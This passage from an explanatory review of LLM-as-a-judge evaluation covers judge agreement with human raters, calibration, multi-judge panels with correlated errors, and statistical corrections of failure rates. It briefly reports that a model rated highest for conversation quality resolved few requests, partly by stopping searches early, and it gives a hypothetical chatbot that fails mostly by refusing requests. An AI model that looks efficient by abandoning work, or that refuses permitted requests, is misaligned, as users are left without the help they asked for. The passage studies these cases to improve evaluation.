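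The question about reasonableness is closest to ordinary judging, because annotators could answer it without the writer's message. The four judge prompts correlated with the annotators' answers to this question at only 0.00 to 0.13. However, the judges again answered questions about equivalence or naturalness instead of reasonableness, and annotators judged more than 80% of messages from every model reasonable. With so few rejections, the correlation can stay low even if raw agreement is high.

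### What combining the metrics adds

The paper reports that combining metrics improved correlation with human ratings by about 30% over the best single metric. The random forest raised the correlation from 0.58 to 0.63 for content (9%) and from 0.41 to 0.61 for style (49%). These gains average close to 30%, but a developer interested in content would gain much less.

The random forest also worked poorly when the researchers applied it, without retraining, to conversations from a site where users compare chatbots and to Topical-Chat, a collection of chats between people. Its correlation for content fell to 0.23 on the chatbot conversations and 0.32 on Topical-Chat, and its correlation for style fell to 0.04 and 0.22. It had probably learned patterns specific to UPHELD.

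The SVM performed much better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.55 on all three datasets. On each dataset, it beat the best single metric for style but was slightly behind the best one for content. It still has a practical advantage for content, because the best single metric was different on each dataset and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use.

A larger obstacle is that all 12 metrics, including the printed judge prompts, compare the new message with the one a person wrote. Conversations between a chatbot and real users don't include such a message. The method can help a developer compare models on a fixed set of scripted conversations, but it can't monitor a chatbot in use unless people first write a reply for every scored turn.

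### Pleasant conversations and completed tasks

A judge that agrees with people about the quality of conversations may still not identify the assistant that resolves the most requests. *ToolTurns* ranked nine models by the quality of their conversations and by the share of requests they resolved, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.23. GPT-5.4-mini came first for quality, with 0.817 out of 1, but resolved 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest share. GLM-5.2 came seventh for quality but resolved 67.9% of requests, the second-highest share.

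GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest calls to the web services, an average of 3.6 per conversation, which helped its efficiency score. On one problem it scored 0.925 for quality but failed all three requests. An assistant can look economical and consistent partly because it stops searching too early.

The published averages show which criteria cause the mismatch. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the nine models' ranking on each criterion and their ranking by resolved requests.

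| Criterion | Weight in the quality score | Correlation with resolved requests |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 30% | 0.60 |
| Adaptability | 10% | 0.58 |
| Relevance | 20% | 0.28 |
| Efficiency | 20% | 0.15 |
| Consistency | 20% | −0.12 |

Three criteria that barely correlate with task success make up 60% of the quality score. A developer who wants a single number could give them less weight, though nine models are too few to set new weights with any confidence. Removing just one model, GPT-5.4-mini, raises the overall correlation from 0.23 to 0.64.

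Both rankings also come from the same judge, so the comparison doesn't check quality against an independent record of what the assistants achieved. When gpt-oss judges whether an assistant has resolved a request, it receives tool results only from that request. An assistant that correctly reuses a result from an earlier request can therefore appear to have invented it. The researchers haven't measured how often this affects the verdict.

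King and Flanigan provide stronger evidence because they ran software tests to check whether each coding assistant had fixed the problem. They also found no clear relationship between naturalness and the share of problems solved. With King and Flanigan's agent design, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini solved almost the same share (58.0% and 58.8%), but the judge rated GPT-5's conversations as less natural. When a program can test the outcome, developers should record that result separately and use the judge for what the program can't measure, such as whether the assistant asked unnecessary questions.

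## Ways to correct a judge's scores

When no program can check the outcome, a developer can change what the judge has to decide or correct its scores afterwards. Some changes are easy to make, such as starting a new session for each item. Rewriting the general instructions barely helped Claude Opus 4.7 in *RankJudge*, but asking the judge a question specific to one conversation can make its task much easier.

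### A question written for one conversation

In the lunch example, a judge using a general rubric has to decide whether the assistant respects every condition the user has set. It has to find the conditions, remember them and compare them with each reply. Someone who has already read the conversation can instead give the judge a turn-local question, such as "Can the user cook this recipe without an oven?" The judge needs only the recipe to answer it, because the person has already done the comparison across turns.

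*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 273 conversations of up to ten turns. Each conversation ends with a user message that the model under test has to answer. In one, the user asks for a restaurant and mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, then later asks for desserts to make for her at home. The annotator's question is whether any suggested recipe contains nuts. The judge gets this question and the final reply, without the earlier conversation.

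The researchers compared this with a judge that read the full history and general pass/fail criteria. The table shows how often GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed with human raters. The researchers reached the same conclusion with Claude as the judge.

| What the conversation tests | Full history, general criteria | Final reply, specific question |
|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction from the first turn | 44% | 92% |
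| Using details the user mentioned earlier | 38% | 95% |
| Editing the right version of a text | 32% | 95% |
| Staying consistent with earlier replies | 31% | 94% |
| Overall | 37% | 94% |

Human raters passed only about 23% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them 77% of the time. The judge with the general criteria agreed with them 37% of the time. It can therefore have failed at most 49% of the replies they failed, and only 18% if it passed every reply they passed. When the judge used the specific questions, the published pass rates imply a κ of about 0.83.

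The experiment changed the question and removed the history at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. The researchers also left out conversations whose question was too hard for the models of the time, which raises the agreement.

A specific question can still be ambiguous. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports that the benchmark's maintainers revised about a fifth of its tasks (54), partly because more than one reply could reasonably count as correct. They also replaced the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and agreement with human raters rose by more than five percentage points. If the old judge had still agreed with human raters 94% of the time, the new one would agree more than 99% of the time. More likely, the old judge did worse on replies from newer models, or the maintainers measured agreement differently.

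*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to spoken conversations and replaced the single question with several criteria. Contributors talked to a voice assistant for three to eight turns until it made a mistake, then wrote yes/no criteria for the failed reply. The 452 conversations have 1,712 criteria, or almost four each. To test the judges, people graded replies by GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro against these criteria, giving 1,712 grades.

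| Judge | κ with human graders |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.873 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.870 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.811 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.808 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.787 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.765 |

These are among the highest values for any multi-turn study, but they measure agreement on single criteria. A reply passes only if it meets all of its criteria, so an error on one criterion can change the overall result. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a reply meets, and these errors are independent, a reply that meets all four of its criteria will fail 19% of the time. The judges also read only the text of a reply, so they can't detect a fault in the assistant's tone of voice.

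Criteria don't remove the effect of length either. Models that wrote longer replies met more criteria, even though some criteria penalised unwanted content, such as a mention of leather products. Gosai and colleagues read replies by the high-scoring Gemini models and found no sign that padding explained the models' scores. Adding criteria doesn't always help. Of the methods RAND tested for grading open-ended answers, a single rubric reduced error the most, by 9 to 25 percentage points.

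The main limit is that whoever writes the questions has to foresee the failure. In both benchmarks, the question writers had seen models fail on the same conversation. A judge that checks only whether a recipe needs an oven will pass one that takes five hours, or one that contradicts the shopping list. Writing the questions is also slow. Trained annotators took 74 minutes to produce one MultiChallenge conversation with its question when they edited an AI draft, and 154 minutes when they started from scratch.

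Writing a question for each conversation is practical for a fixed test set, where the same question can grade every new model, but not for thousands of live chats that nobody has read. A developer can still write questions for failures that recur in a product, such as "Did the assistant place the order without a clear confirmation?" The judge then has to search the transcript for the evidence, so the 94% agreement on MultiChallenge doesn't indicate how well it will do.

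### Fitting the scores to human ratings

Calibration leaves the judge alone and corrects its scores. People rate a sample of conversations that the judge has also scored, and the developer fits a rule that predicts the human rating from the judge's score. The simplest is a straight line:

corrected score = a + b × judge's score

If the judge is one point too harsh everywhere, the fit gives a = 1 and b = 1. If it also bunches its scores in the middle of the scale, b will be greater than 1, which spreads them out. The developer then applies the fitted line to conversations that people haven't rated.

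*MELISSA* (2025) tested a correction of this kind on 100 technical interviews conducted by an AI system and rated by experts. The method divides each interview into parts, has a model evaluate them, and learns from the experts' ratings how to correct the model's bias. The correction alone reduced the error by more than half. GPT-4o-mini's corrected scores were closer to the experts' ratings than Claude 3.5's uncorrected scores, at about a tenth of the cost. The same correction might have improved Claude 3.5 too, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini is the better judge.

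The paper concludes that language models struggle more with the scale than with telling good from bad. An invented example shows why a large fall in average error is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Five people's ratings are known, and the judge scores conversations A to D one point too low. In E, it overlooks the oven recipe and gives a 4. The typical difference is one point, so the correction adds one.

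| Conversation | People | Judge | Error before | Corrected score | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

The average error falls by half, but the error on the missed failure grows from two points to three. No other line or curve would solve this, because the judge gave A and E the same score, and any rule based on that score alone must give them the same corrected score. A rule that gave both a 3.5 would be right on average but still wrong for each one.

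For the same reason, a correction that always rises with the judge's score can't change the ranking of conversations. A developer could add other information to the fit, such as reply length to reduce a length bias. That works only for biases the developer can measure, and the fit may not carry over to new conversations, as happened with one of the combined metrics that Subasic and colleagues trained.

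*MELISSA* also tested an audit step, in which the system checks its own evaluation and can revise it. The audit may help to show how confident the system is, but when the evaluation was already well calibrated, the audit often made unnecessary changes that lowered its accuracy. Although a second check can in principle find a missed fault, in these interviews it could not replace fitting the scores to expert ratings.

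### Learning from five judges

Another approach is to combine the verdicts of several judges, in the hope that their mistakes differ, but every evaluation then requires running all of them. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used several judges only to produce training data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash compare about 11,000 pairs of Chinese multi-turn conversations, then trained a small evaluator, MTDEval, on the verdicts.

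MTDEval converts a conversation into a list of numbers using a model based on Llama-3-8B, and a small added network turns those numbers into a quality score. Training adjusts the network so that the scores predict which conversation the judges preferred. The probability that B is better than A is

P(B better) = Φ((score of B − score of A) / (√2 · σ))

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal distribution, and σ is the assumed uncertainty in each score. Training also estimates how often each judge is right and gives the more reliable judges more influence.

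The researchers tested MTDEval on Daily-MTD, a set of 600 everyday conversations of 2 to 10 turns between students and chatbots. Five language researchers rated the conversations. The table compares MTDEval with four of the judges it learned from.

| Evaluator | Single ratings: Pearson | Single ratings: Spearman | Pairs, ties included | Pairs, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTDEval | 0.662 | 0.523 | 65.3% | 81.9% |
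| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.669 | 0.396 | 68.0% | 80.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.665 | 0.460 | 66.3% | 79.7% |
| Grok-3 | 0.687 | 0.448 | 66.7% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.691 | 0.440 | 64.9% | 78.2% |

MTDEval ranks single conversations better than any of the four, but its Pearson correlation is slightly lower than theirs. Its lead of 1.3 percentage points on pairs without ties amounts to at most four of the 300 pairs made from the 600 conversations. With ties included, DeepSeek-R1 does better. MTDEval's practical advantage is speed, because it doesn't write out an answer. It rates a conversation in 0.10 seconds on two consumer graphics cards, compared with 0.41 seconds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

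The small evaluator matched human preferences more often than the four large judges did on how conversational, creative and emotionally fitting the replies were. It did worse than all four on accuracy, logic and relevance. On accuracy, it agreed with people in 72% of pairs, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. A developer who mainly fears wrong answers would be better off with one of the large judges used to train the small evaluator.

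Training on all five judges consistently worked better than training on any one of them. The number of judges mattered less. Removing DeepSeek-R1, the most reliable judge, lowered accuracy on Daily-MTD pairs without ties by 0.9 points, and adding o4-mini as a sixth judge raised it by 0.4.

### Why shared errors remain

MTDEval's training assumes that the judges err independently. If all five prefer the longer of two conversations because of its length, their agreement looks like strong evidence that the longer one is better. The training data contains no human verdicts that could correct this error, so the evaluator learns the bias. The researchers acknowledge that the judges' biases can carry over to the evaluator.

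Voting has the same weakness, and can make it worse for failures that judges rarely detect. For example, three judges might each catch 30% of failures and wrongly fail 1.1% of good conversations, like the judge in the example of 100 conversations.

| Rule | Failures caught, independent errors | Good conversations failed, independent errors | Failures caught, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 1.1% | 30% |
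| At least two of three must fail it | 22% | under 0.1% | 30% |
| Any one of three may fail it | 66% | 3.3% | 30% |

A majority vote among three judges lowers recall even when their errors are independent, because a judge that detects a failure is usually outvoted by two that don't. Failing a conversation when any judge flags it catches many more failures but also produces more false alarms. If all three judges miss the same failures, neither rule catches failures that a single judge would miss.

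Real judges are closer to the last column than their different makers would suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one short text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

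k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On 1,000 items, the correlation between the nine judges' errors (φ) was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers. The texts are short and people disagree on many of the items, so the exact figures may not hold for conversations. The panel was also equivalent to about two independent votes when the judges chose the better of two replies,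 a task closer to ordinary judging.

When all the judges share an error, human labels help more than extra votes because they can reveal it. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* found that, on open-ended tasks, a regression fitted to a small human-labelled sample estimated a model's quality more accurately than any voting rule it tested.

### Estimating the true failure rate

Sometimes a developer doesn't need to know which conversations failed, only how many. If the judge's error rates are known, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests can correct the reported rate:

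true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The reported rate is the share of all conversations that the judge marks as failing. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of good conversations that the judge passes. The formula reverses the earlier calculation by getting the true rate from the reported one.

In the example of 100 conversations, the judge reports 4%, with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.989. The formula gives 0.029 / 0.289, or 10%, which is the number of failures that people found. A judge that reports 5%, with a sensitivity of 0.22 and a specificity of 0.99, gives

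(0.05 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.22 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19

so the true failure rate would be about 19%, almost four times the reported one.

The sensitivity of 0.22 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.55) comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of a coffee-ordering assistant. No one measured the specificity. The table shows the estimated failure rate for a reported rate of 5% under different assumptions.

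| Sensitivity | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.99 | Specificity 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.063 | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| 0.22 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.547 | 0% | 7% | 9% |

With a specificity of 0.95, false alarms alone would account for the whole 5%. With a specificity of 0.99, the estimate could be anything from 7% to 75%. Another problem, which Zhang and colleagues point out, is that their 0.22 is a share of recurring patterns of failure, while the formula needs the share of failing conversations that the judge catches. The 19% therefore illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate for that assistant.

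The formula doesn't work when the judge reports no defects. With the same error rates, a reported rate of zero gives −0.01 / 0.21, or about −5%, which is impossible. With a specificity of 1, it gives 0%, even for the batch in which the coffee assistant's release gate missed all 23 confirmed defects.

If a judge's sensitivity is known, a reported failure rate of zero can still put an upper limit on the true rate. Suppose a judge reliably catches 22% of failures and reports none in 100 conversations. A true failure rate above about 13% is then unlikely, because the judge would probably have caught at least one. At a sensitivity of 6.3%, the limit rises to about 47%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero rate can't limit the true one. That is right for their gate, which ignored the judge's scores and so may have had no sensitivity to these defects at all, but it is too strong for a judge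 with known sensitivity.

### How many human labels the correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Leaving out their adjustment for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[y(1 − y)/n + x² · s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − x)² · c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

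Here y is the reported rate over n conversations, x is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ failing conversations, and c is the specificity measured on m₀ good ones. The main problem is that a small denominator magnifies errors. For the judge above, s + c − 1 is 0.21, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes an error of almost five points in the corrected rate.

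Suppose the judge flags 5% of 1,000 conversations as failing, and its error rates are measured on 50 failing and 200 good conversations labelled by people. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 19%, with a 95% range from 6% to 32%. Running the judge on a million conversations would only narrow the range to between 7% and 31%, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 labelled failures.

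If those 250 conversations were a random sample, the human labels alone already give a better estimate than the corrected judge. People found 50 failures, or 20%, with a range from about 15% to 25%. Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 when half the replies fail, and about 0.93 when 10% fail. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of single replies.

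The correction removes bias when the labels are good. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often each of six chatbots won in Chatbot Arena, calibrating with human votes on 10% of the comparisons. For all six, the corrected estimates were on average closer to the human win rates than the uncorrected ones, and the 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could distinguish only chatbots whose win rates were far apart.

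A method called prediction-powered inference uses the same labels differently. It starts from the failure rate that people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it by the judge's results:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

When the judge is poor, the weight λ is small, so the estimate stays close to the one from human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports simulations in which a version of this method remained reliable at levels of judge quality where the Rogan-Gladen estimate did not. The method requires a labelled sample that resembles the rest of the conversations, but the Rogan-Gladen formula can use a sample with many more failures than usual, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

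Relying on that condition is risky when a developer compares two chatbots but measures the judge's error rates on only one. Suppose chatbot A fails 20% of its conversations, mostly by refusing requests, and the judge catches 60% of these failures. Chatbot B fails 25%, mostly by answering when it should have asked a question, and the judge catches 30%. If the judge's specificity is 0.99 for both, it marks 12.8% of A's conversations and 8.3% of B's as failures. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 20% for A and 12% for B, so B appears much better than A even though it fails more often.

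Fiedler found such a reversal in real data, though with exam questions rather than conversations. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 on biology answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on those by Qwen 2.5 7B. A biology comparison that used one model's calibration for both favoured the wrong model with high confidence. To rule this out, a developer has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot, which requires much of the labelling that a shared calibration was meant to avoid.
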